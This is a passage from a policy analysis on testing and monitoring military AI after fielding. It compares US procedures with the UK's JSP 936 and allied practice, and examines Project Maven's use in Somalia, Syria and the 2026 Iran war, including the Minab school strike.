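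Ten selected projects can't show how common this is among the 378 AI uses the department had reported by February 2026. Even if the ten had been chosen at random, three such answers would be consistent with a rate of about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, when it may be reasonable not to have settled the monitoring plans. But "don't know" is still a concern, because a team that leaves the question until after fielding may have no records to monitor.

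Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are not binding because they come from a memorandum, not a department instruction. In February 2026, the division that promotes them had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Its working council, where the services and agencies compare problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but according to GAO it had done neither by 22 October.

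### Independent tester, programme office or using command

Someone has to be able to stop a system that no longer works, and there are three obvious candidates.

Independent testers have no schedule or sales to protect, unlike the Patriot programme office, which scored its own missile. A test agency could also compare all five drone companies, which none of their commanders can do. But the agency does not bear the consequences of losing a useful system. If analysts working alone find 55% of vehicles, a tester who withdrew the detector for finding only 73% would leave the companies worse off. DOT&E also currently has too few people to judge every fielded system and not enough expertise in some fields.

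A tester could avoid judgement by applying a rule that everyone agreed beforehand, but rules produce false alarms. Suppose a bad monthly audit automatically restricts a company's detector. With a 5% false-alarm risk per audit, the chance that at least one of the five companies is wrongly restricted in a year is about 95%. With the Bonferroni correction, it is still about 22%. That risk would be tolerable if the restriction were mild and a retest followed within days, but not if the company lost its detector for months.

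The programme office knows the software best, controls the contract, and can reissue an old version or order a repair. It can also act fastest when the fault lies in an update, and on the software pathway it already decides which releases go out. But withdrawing a system means admitting that its own programme has failed. The Navy knew about the Triton's deficiencies and fielded the drone anyway. Programme offices also do not always keep the records needed for a good decision. GAO assessed ten Pentagon programmes developing software and found that four were not using the required metrics and management tools (Petersen 2024, *GAO Calls On Agile DOD Software Developers to Comply With Required Metrics*).

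One argument for letting the using command decide is that it suffers the consequences of keeping a bad system or dropping a useful one. A commander knows whether the company needs the detector tonight, despite its flaws, and can stop using it in a minute without asking anyone. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects warfighters to decide when to deploy AI systems, and says they need to understand the systems' limits, which takes testing as well as training. Commanders are poorly placed to learn those limits on their own, because the detector's users can't see the vehicles it misses and each company sees only its own ground.

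Dividing the decision makes sense because stopping for a night and withdrawing for good require different knowledge. A commander should be able to suspend the detector at any time, without giving a reason that would count against the unit, and should receive every audit result when the programme office does. The test agency should be able to impose a restriction agreed before fielding, such as a ban on clearing routes, whenever an audit result falls below the agreed mark. The programme office would then have to fix the detector or show in a retest that it works. Only the decision authority could lift the restriction without a retest, and would have to do so in writing, with reasons, within a week or so. The decision authority would also decide on permanent withdrawal, after a trial comparing analysts with and without the detector.

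This arrangement needs little new authority. A decision authority could write the restriction, and the test agency's right to impose it, into the conditions for first fielding without waiting for Congress. An official could still overrule the testers, but the signed reasons would show who did so and what that official knew. For a programme that DOT&E oversees, the law already entitles the director to request those reasons.

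## Through-life assurance of defence AI in the UK and allied forces

If an AI system in service with British forces behaves outside its acceptable bounds, it "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". This rule comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, which applies to the armed forces and the ministry's civilian staff. If a vehicle detector started missing lorries in snow, British officials would have to withdraw it, provided somebody had defined the bounds and noticed that the detector had crossed them. American officials mostly have no such duty, so a decision authority there could choose whether to withdraw the detector.

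### What is compulsory and what is advice

JSP 936 covers defence projects that include AI, from concept to disposal. The ministry lists object detection software for surveillance among its examples, so the directive would cover the vehicle detector. Public search engines and low-risk office tools are exempt. The directive uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended practice.

| Stage | Compulsory | Recommended |
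|---|---|---|
| Planning | Assess the ethical risk; take legal advice | Keep agreed, version-controlled plans |
| Requirements | Define the operating conditions and performance targets; analyse hazards | State how testers will demonstrate each requirement |
| Data | Keep training, test and verification data separate; record where the data came from | Collect the verification data separately |
| Testing | Test across the stated conditions, including their edges; show safe behaviour outside them | Give evidence that the testing was sufficient |
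| Buying | Make suppliers show that they are competent | Consider access to data and algorithms throughout the system's life |
| Use and updates | Monitor performance and surroundings; test old and new behaviour after an update | Have an expert check outputs behind risky decisions |

The directive's compulsory steps contain no numbers. A project must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which could mean every week or every year, so a reviewer has to ask what rate the project chose and why. A team that cannot meet a requirement may depart from it if the team assesses and manages the extra risk. In its covering note, the ministry describes the directive as an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

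The ministry planned a second part of JSP 936 containing guidance, but that part's risk assessment toolkit is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the Defence AI Centre published a handbook for practitioners in 2026, organised around the life of an AI system. The ministry has promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

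### The safety case behind the directive

British defence engineers were writing safety cases long before they began assessing AI. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, defines "safe" as "freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm". A safety case therefore addresses how much risk remains and whether someone should accept it.

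A complete safety case can still miss a serious danger. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger. The people compiling the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. People could likewise assume that an AI detector is safe because analysts confirm 91% of its boxes.

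Under JSP 936, teams must analyse the particular risks of the AI and add them to the safety case of the larger system, which for the detector would be the drone and its ground station. They do not need a separate safety case for each AI model. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to specific code in a trained network, as they can in ordinary software, so the team must show that the training method and the data together meet the intent of the requirement.

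The ministry also allows the argument that AI is no riskier than the method it replaces. That comparison has to cover each kind of vehicle, because a detector can find more vehicles overall while missing more of the most dangerous ones. Suppose analysts alone find 55 of every 100 vehicles and the detector finds 73, but the analysts find 70 of every 100 armoured carriers and the detector finds only 50. Analysts who come to rely on the detector would then report more lorries and fewer armoured carriers, the vehicles most likely to kill someone.

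Some American researchers want a similar structure. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which is not official policy, proposes that the Pentagon organise its evidence around explicit claims, in three phases: prepare, establish and maintain assurance.

### The vehicle detector under the British rules

A British team would begin by identifying its organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, a post that each major part of the ministry must fill. It would then assess the detector's ethical risk, which in British usage includes physical harm as well as bias and unclear accountability. The rating determines who approves the project. A critical risk goes to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to a minister. A major risk goes to a defence-wide body such as the Investment Approvals Committee. The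 Army could approve a moderate or minor risk itself.

The rating is based on the risk that remains when the controls are working. If the Army forbids the drone company to use the boxes to clear roads, the detector might be rated moderate risk. If the company ignores the ban, the risk is higher than the official accepted, but the rating stays the same. An evaluator should look for evidence that the company follows the ban before relying on the rating.

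The team must also define the conditions in which the detector is meant to work, which the UK Ministry of Defence calls its operational design domain. For the first company, that would be bare ground by day and night. The team must show that the detector meets the 80% target in those conditions, with a level of confidence that matches the harm a failure could do, and that it behaves safely outside them. The detector does not have to find 80% of vehicles in snow, for example, but the team might have to show that the ground station warns the analyst when snow appears.

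When the ministry's purchasing organisation hands the detector to the Army, the Army's senior AI officer must understand and accept the risk of using it. From then on, the Army has to monitor the conditions the detector operates in as well as its performance. Snow would take the detector outside its approved conditions even if nobody had measured a fall in recall. The British therefore have a clearer trigger than the Americans, whose manual leaves each programme to write its own.

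After retraining, the team must test both existing and new behaviour, partly to check for catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it learned earlier. These tests would catch a version that finds more lorries but fewer armoured carriers, if the team counts the carriers separately. The team must also show that performance holds up after substantial changes to the ground station, such as a new processor. If a change alters the overall risk, the team must repeat the ethical assessment, and the decision may then go to a more senior official. Using the detector's boxes to choose targets would probably be such a change, since the ministry gives special attention to AI used to deliver lethal force.

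JSP 936 applies until a system leaves service, but it covers disposal only in a general requirement for secure design. It also requires a model trained on classified footage to be classified at least as highly as the footage, so the Army could not scrap a ground station with the detector's weights still on its drive. The Army would have to decide for itself who keeps the logs, the withheld footage and the old versions of the detector, which investigators might need years later.

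The main differences from the American process are in the paperwork and the officials:

| Question | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What are the main documents? | Test strategy, test plan and test report | Ethical risk assessment, additions to the wider safety case, annual assurance statement |
| Who approves first use? | The decision authority | An official whose rank depends on the risk rating |
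| Who checks the developer's results? | The service test agency, with DOT&E for listed programmes | A separate verification team; the directive does not specify its employer |
| What if it fails in service? | Officials may stop it | It must come out of use, but no named official has the job |

### Who owns the risk in service

The weakest part of the British arrangement is that the table names no official to judge whether the evidence is adequate throughout a system's life. The UK Ministry of Defence expects "risk owners" to do this, but JSP 936 leaves their identity to its general rules on risk. The senior AI officer accepts the risk at handover but does not test or certify systems. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". Local staff manage most risks, and the senior official responsible for a project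 reports the more serious ones upwards.

The officer who accepted the detector's risk may therefore be several steps away from the labellers who find that it now detects only 73% of vehicles. A careful project would close this gap at handover by recording a minimum detection rate, such as 80% over a month, and naming the officer who must act when the detector falls below it. Without a number, people could argue about what is acceptable for as long as the snow lasts.

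A numerical threshold makes the duty strict, so the company would have to give up a detector that finds 73% of vehicles and go back to finding 55% without it. The review would need to happen within days, and the reviewer could reasonably return the detector with a ban on using it to clear roads. The American arrangement avoids this sudden loss, but it lets a failing system stay in use without review.

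### The British version of the continuum

The UK Ministry of Defence's paper *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, known as FATE (Future Advantage Through Evaluation), is the nearest British equivalent to Collins and Senechal's article. In a September 2024 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2024), a minister described the paper as recently published, and the ministry updated it in January 2026. The ministry wants testing to inform decisions "from day one, through life" instead of serving mainly as a separate gate.

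The UK Ministry of Defence proposes more simulation and more testing in the field, during training, exercises and operations. This is partly because satellites watch British ranges and testers there cannot easily reproduce a modern electronic battlefield. The ministry concludes that it cannot afford realistic live tests of its most complex systems within the UK. Under the proposal, test teams would take equipment to the units and combine their own measurements with data the systems already record.

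To test the detector, a deployed test team could send lorries with logged positions past the company's drones in the snow. This would supply the ground truth that the company's records lack.

The ministry also wants "a shift from testing performance to coaching it". Engineers would learn of faults sooner, but testers who had helped a contractor improve a detector would then be judging partly their own work. FATE has no separate report like DOT&E's to protect against this.

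FATE is still a set of plans. The UK Ministry of Defence's landing page, *Defence Test and Evaluation*, presents the initiatives "without prejudice or commitment" and subject to approval. According to another ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Defence*, the programme to build the necessary technical and commercial foundations is intended to finish by the early 2030s, and its funding depends on the Defence Investment Plan. In January 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence (2026) told suppliers that it was developing a requirement for future test services that would be for military advantage "rather than solely for equipment acceptance".

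### Evidence that anyone follows the rules

The ministry's October 2025 report is the most direct public evidence of how its organisations apply JSP 936. Seventeen of them, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have nominated senior AI officers, and over half of the ministry's organisations have introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The ministry says implementation is at a "formative stage", and all the officers named a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem in their statements.

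The report summarises statements that these organisations wrote about themselves. It does not name any AI systems, give any test results, or count the systems reviewed, restricted or withdrawn. It is good evidence that organisations have filled the posts, but very weak evidence that anyone properly monitors fielded systems.

The named early adopters are also organisations, not systems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) name the Army and the Submarine Delivery Agency among the frontrunners in applying the directive, which was then unpublished. A House of Lords committee finished its inquiry into AI in weapon systems in 2023, before there was a directive to comply with. A later House of Commons report dealt with AI capacity and expertise in defence.

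The monitoring rule may fail first in contracts. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* points out that Britain has no separate purchasing route for software or AI, so it buys AI under assumptions made for hardware. The ministry's 2024 procurement model allows for repeated upgrades, but CSIS finds that contracts do not yet reflect either these upgrades or the monitoring duty. The Army could then be required to monitor the detector without a right to see the contractor's logs.

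Cockburn and Farrow reached a related conclusion in a June 2026 paper, which PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* summarises. They identified eight areas of difficulty, including how to judge whether evidence and arguments are adequate, and called for better methods and guidance. Their analysis starts from the requirements of JSP 936, so it helps explain why compliance would be difficult but does not establish how often projects comply.

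### NATO and Australia

The UK Ministry of Defence considers NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI closely aligned with its own. When JSP 936 appeared, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was also developing a certification standard for responsible AI. A certificate could save allies from checking each other's procedures from scratch, but they would still need test results to know whether, for example, a particular detector works in Norwegian snow.

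Australia adopted the whole-life idea early. Its Department of Defence launched the *Defence Test and Evaluation Strategy* in September 2021, under which testing informs decisions from the first concept, through service, to disposal. The strategy sets out the department's goals for testing by 2030.

Australian rules for using AI in targeting are less settled. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, offers draft procedures for units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. It also compares the policies of Australia's coalition partners, summarising the British one as "appropriate human oversight". But JSP 936 uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement", which covers decisions in design and testing as well as monitoring by an operator. Officers in a coalition need the exact wording because a national rule may determine which tests a system had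 to pass.

### What allies would have to share

Under JSP 936, British forces that use foreign AI cannot accept an ally's test result as it stands. The senior AI officer must be satisfied that the AI meets British policy, and the evidence must include a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that the officer check as far as possible that the ally will use it in line with that policy.

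Allies can also misread each other's reports. In British usage, developers use "test data" to decide when a model has had enough training, which is closer to what Americans call validation data. A separate team then uses "verification data", the nearest equivalent of the American independent test set. An American official who read that a British detector had scored 90% on test data could easily overrate the score.

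Differences in counting rules cause similar problems. Suppose American testers count only vehicles in view for at least three seconds and report that the detector found 340 of 400, or 85%. If British testers also count vehicles in view for one second, they might add 50 vehicles, of which the detector found 15. The detector's result for the same flights would then be 355 of 450, or 79%, which is below its 80% requirement.

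The total also does not show how recall varies with conditions. If the detector found 270 of 300 vehicles on bare ground and 70 of 100 in snow, a British unit that expects 70% of target vehicles to be in snow should expect a recall of only about 76%.

Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that a system with a 95% reliable algorithm may do worse than one with a 90% reliable algorithm if its users struggle to correct the errors. For example, if a detector finds 80 of 100 vehicles, American analysts who notice half of those it misses would bring the total to 90, while British analysts who notice a fifth would bring it to 84. An ally that borrows the detector therefore has to test it with its own analysts.

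A useful package of evidence would contain at least:

- the exact software version, its settings and the hardware used
- the rules for counting vehicles and false boxes
- the hits and misses for each condition, including trials the detector failed
- who ran the test, and whether they had any stake in the result
- the changes that would make the result expire

Secrecy will make some of this difficult. Allies could avoid sharing footage if each ran the other's detector on its own withheld video and sent back only the counts. Each would then have to trust the other with its software, and the UK would need to check that export controls allowed it to modify and use what it received.

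In the session Helmer and colleagues report, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth of the Australian Army said that sharing performance data was crucial for collaboration. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thought complete agreement between militaries was unrealistic and preferred to build on standards that many already accept. Michael Boardman of Dstl said that testing must be repeated when the context changes, possibly quickly and in the theatre of operations.

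Allies would have to pass on those later results as well. If an American company finds that the detector cannot see lorries under a new kind of net, a British company using the same version needs to hear within days, even though the warning would reveal a weakness in American equipment. JSP 936 does not require such warnings to allies, so the two forces would have to agree to send them before sharing the detector.

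## Does continuous evaluation make troops the testers?

When testers keep collecting evidence after fielding, the first person to meet a fault may be a soldier on a mission or a civilian near the target. If a vehicle detector misses an armoured carrier in war instead of on a test range, the carrier may open fire on a convoy. Critics charge that the Pentagon is moving this risk from the programme to people who never agreed to bear it. Soldiers accept danger when they enlist, but they rarely choose their equipment, and nobody asks civilians living where the drones fly whether they accept the risk.

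Schedule pressure strengthens the objection that continuous evaluation makes troops the testers. Once officials can describe a fielded system as still under evaluation, a manager who is running late can more easily justify skipping the test before fielding. The later test may then be delayed, as several of the P-8A's were. Combat is also a poor way to find some faults, such as failures to detect vehicles. In the worst case, troops bear the risks of testing the system and nobody learns how well it works.

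### Who makes the charge

In Congress, the charge comes mainly from critics of the cuts to DOT&E. On 12 August 2026, members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had created "significant and unnecessary risk" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They reminded him that Congress set up the testing office after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. They asked him to explain by 26 August how he would reduce the risk of troops receiving weapons without documented evaluations, and whether defence companies had helped decide which programmes DOT&E would stop overseeing.

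The members do not object to testing after fielding. They approvingly cite GAO's case for rapid, repeated testing, and complain that the Pentagon is removing the independent people who would do it.

Kane and Chaudhry make a similar argument about generative AI in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks. They consider testing a model once and deploying it forever obsolete, because these models change constantly. But they write that the Pentagon relies on vendors' test scores, and that in May it went from one approved frontier AI vendor to eight on its most secret networks without adding enough evaluators. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,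 critics warn*).

These critics therefore agree with Collins and Senechal on a good deal, and would disagree only if later testing replaced earlier testing.

### The cost of waiting

Hegseth's answer is that delay also kills, as in his remark about trading acquisition risk for operational risk. In the same November 2025 speech, Military Times reported, he said, "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle." At a Senate hearing the following spring, he argued that the United States must stay ahead in AI because it helps with so many military tasks, including targeting (Lee 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

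Hegseth's argument can hold up numerically. Suppose a new detector raises the share of vehicles found from 55% to 73% but lowers the share of armoured carriers found from 70% to 50%. If the Army fields it six months early to a company that meets 1,000 vehicles a month, 100 of them carriers, the company finds 1,080 more vehicles overall but 120 fewer carriers in that time. Whether that saves lives depends on what the additional missed carriers do, and nobody would know about them without a trial that counts carriers separately. A trial with 100 carriers would usually reveal the drop and might take two weeks. The argument is a good reason to drop a test when its results aren't worth the delay, but a poor one for fielding a system with no test at all.

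Supporters of military AI have also argued that it would have saved specific people. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that one member of the team behind Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video programme, wrote that the victims would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That claim is hard to credit without more evidence, since the people who ordered the strike could see the car and were wrong about who was in it. The Patriot battery at Dhahran is a better example of deadly delay, because its corrected software arrived the day after the Scud hit. But that software was a repair for a known fault, not a new weapon waiting to be tested.

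Defenders of the continuum can also point out that gated testing misses faults. Patriot passed its engineering tests and then chased debris in the Gulf War, and the P-8A's spare-parts problem took years of use to appear. These cases are a sound reason to add later evidence while keeping what earlier testing provides. Collins and Senechal did not ask to drop the earlier evidence and, like GAO, also wanted testers involved sooner.

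Troops can also be testers outside combat. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps improved the Maven Smart System, the software platform that came out of Project Maven, through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a case study from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that the corps matched the most efficient artillery targeting in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers. That comparison covers staffing and speed, not whether the corps picked the right targets. But soldiers found the software's awkward parts during exercises, where their mistakes killed nobody.

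### Project Maven from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven is the most useful public case because the Pentagon fielded it early, kept changing it, and then relied on it in a large war. It includes models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, puts the models' detections on a map with other intelligence and lets users match weapons to targets.

Before the project began, experts advised the Pentagon to choose a narrow problem in which lives were not at stake and occasional failures would not be disastrous, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The first fielding, in Somalia in December 2017, came fairly close to meeting those conditions. Special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. When it later began to help them, its detections were still wrong more than half the time, as Kraus recounts from Katrina Manson's book on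 the project. The operators were the testers, but they could switch the software off and work as they had before.

Less than two years later, during the October 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that the vehicle carried three labourers going home from an olive press. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm. A tester would have scored the detection as correct because there was a vehicle. Neither recall nor a count of false detections measures whether a vehicle belongs to the enemy, so using the software for strikes instead of surveillance required a new claim about what it could do and a new test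 of that claim.

Shabibi also used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived and the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of his article, strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum count of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, an increase from 0.39 to 0.52 deaths per strike. But shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had designated a part of Somalia where strikes had previously required near certainty as an area of active hostilities. Outsiders also don't know which strikes used AI. The comparison has the same weakness as the Gulf War damage data. It can't show that Maven caused more deaths, and it doesn't support the claim that Maven prevented any.

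The most recent public accuracy figures date from 2024 and originally come from Bloomberg. Nordot relays that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven's AI did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. War on the Rocks attributes the first two figures to evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps and applies them to objects in general, which may be a looser reading of the same result. Without newer data, nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed.

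Software that recognises 60% of tanks can still find more of them than analysts who recognise 84%, because it can cover more imagery. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. If analysts can watch a tenth of the video and recognise 84% of the tanks in it, they find about eight of every 100 tanks. Software that covers all the video and recognises 60% of the tanks would find 60. A commander would still need to know how many other things the software labels as tanks, which the published figures don't include.

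The corps did check the software repeatedly. In 2024 its deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the Maven Smart System a "C" in AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. He said that every 90 days observers watch analysts confirm or reject the software's labels, and the corps compares the results with a 2020 baseline. Few programmes have described anything so close to continuous evaluation. As Cogbill described it, though, the check covers how analysts respond to labels, so it could miss tanks that the software never labelled.

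American forces began the war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS, and the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, according to War on the Rocks. The tank-recognition score does not mean that 40% of those strikes hit the wrong thing, because people reviewed the targets, and many targets may have come from existing intelligence files, to which the score does not apply.

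The pace of review is a better reason for concern. Adding language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), where Manson explains that the military's ability to cross-check is eroding. The targeting cell in the Army's exercises had 20 people. If that many people each worked 12 hours on 5,000 targets, each target would get under three minutes of one person's time, compared with about 14 minutes at 1,000 targets. Central Command's actual staffing is not public.

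In written testimony to Congress in May 2026, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said the Iran war was validating the department's approach "in real time" (Stanley, 2026). He cited a fourfold increase in users, an eightfold increase in daily data consumption, and a fall in the time needed to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. None of these figures measures the accuracy of Maven's output. By November the war was still unresolved, and the former State Department official Steven Feldstein said leaders had confused speed and scale with victory (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

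### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Bloomberg, reporting on an internal Pentagon investigation, put the death toll at 123 children, while a UN-backed mission says more than 150 people died, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Pentagon has not published the investigation.

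American databases still listed the Minab school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, then built tools to look for such inconsistencies. Officials also blamed the rushed timetable and cuts to civilian-protection staff. The public reporting does not show that AI chose the school as a target.

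Of all the evidence about Maven, this comes closest to proving the critics right. People misunderstood what the system would catch, and this came to light after missiles had hit a school. Testers could have exposed the misunderstanding in an exercise by planting 50 out-of-date records among 1,000 targets, giving the staff as little time as they would have in war, and counting how many of those records the staff caught.

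In another case, an analyst asked a chatbot about a ship's cargo manifest, and a second analyst used another AI tool to put the answer into the standard military format. The resulting report, that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear material to Iran, was entirely false. American marines were minutes from boarding the ship when commanders called them off, according to BNT's *Американските въоръжени сили вече използват изкуствен интелект в мащабни размери*, which relays CNN. Units were choosing their own AI tools without a common standard, so probably no one had tested the two tools together.

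Neither case shows that cutting DOT&E put a faulty weapon into troops' hands, and GAO's June audit identified a risk of this but no confirmed instance. The lack of a confirmed instance is only mildly reassuring, because DOT&E is the office that would document one.

### Ukraine and Brave1

Ukraine openly invites foreign arms companies to test their products in combat. In July 2025 Brave1, its state-backed defence technology group, announced a scheme for this called Test in Ukraine. Reuters reported at the time that a company would send its product and train Ukrainian soldiers to use it, partly online. The soldiers would then try it at the front and send back reports.

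Ukraine has a stronger justification than most countries for having troops test unproven equipment, because it is fighting off an invasion, its own government runs the scheme, and an unproven jammer may be the only one a unit can get. Testing at the front also exposes equipment to an enemy who keeps adapting. But soldiers' reports, like the analysts' confirmed boxes, can leave out what the system missed. A crew can report that an interceptor brought down six drones without knowing how many flew past unseen. The scheme as announced included feedback for the company, but the announcement didn't mention a pass mark, a limit on the number of units or a rule for stopping a trial. Brave1 may apply all of these in practice.

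American officers have learned from the same war. The 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to the Ukrainians, 267 of them on its busiest day, according to Kraus. Nordot quotes the corps's commander at the time, Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, telling the New York Times that the war "became our laboratory". Americans gained much of the knowledge, while Ukrainian soldiers and people living near the targets bore most of the risk.

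### Which policies the charge fits

The charge is fair to some versions of continuous evaluation and unfair to others, depending mostly on what has to happen before fielding.

| Policy | Before fielding | After fielding | Does the charge fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and Senechal's proposal | Earlier and more realistic tests | Little detail | No, if a programme adopts all of it |
| The 2024 operational test rules | An independent test, though some units get the system first | Each programme sets its own triggers | Partly, for early fielding |
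| The Software Acquisition Pathway | An independent test of the first release | Smaller tests and value assessments | Partly, for later releases |
| Rapid prototypes outside DOT&E's list | A demonstration | Little independent reporting | Mostly |
| New AI models within 30 days | Whatever testers can finish in a month | Depends on the programme | Yes, unless units keep the old model until testers finish |
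| The British directive | Tests across the stated conditions | A failing system must come out of use | Not on paper |

Maven does not fit neatly in any row. It had exercises, a baseline and regular checks, which is more than its harshest critics acknowledge. The military then used it in war at a scale and speed for which no accuracy results are public.

### A checklist for monitored fielding

An evaluator can tell monitored fielding from untested fielding by asking five questions. A programme should be able to answer each with a document dated before the first unit received the system.

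| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Did it meet a minimum beforehand? | A designed test of the intended use, with a pass mark | Only speed, user numbers or the vendor's own scores |
| Do users know its limits? | A page listing the untested conditions, and a drill in which users met the system's errors | Staff expect it to catch errors it was not designed to catch |
| How many people could it harm? | A cap on units, places and uses | Its use spreads from watching to striking without a new test |
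| When does its use stop? | A number, a deadline and a named official | "Significant degradation" |
| Who reads the data independently? | Someone outside the programme and the vendor, who sees the misses as well as the hits | The programme announces its own success |

The first question matters most, because good answers to the other four cannot make up for a bad answer to it. A small unit that knows the detector's limits is still running an experiment if nobody has shown that the detector works. The cap in the third row has to cover civilians too, because a single headquarters can choose 1,000 targets in a day.

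The fourth question needs a short deadline as well as a number. A proposed amendment to the defence bill, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would have the Pentagon set an evidentiary standard and a testing protocol for deciding whether a system endangers human control. The Pentagon would have to reassess its decisions at least every two years, and a model updated monthly could go through 24 versions in that time.

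On the public record, Maven's use in Iran does badly on the last question. Shortly after the war began, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee said they had no clear picture of how the military was using AI, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what part AI played in selecting targets, as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* reports. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Ansari, 2026) proposed that the Secretary report to Congress on the use of AI in the strikes between 28 February and 10 June, within 60 days of the bill becoming law. If Congress wants to know whether the war validated Maven, the report would need to include how many targets reviewers rejected, which strikes hit something other than the intended target, and which version of the software was in use each time.
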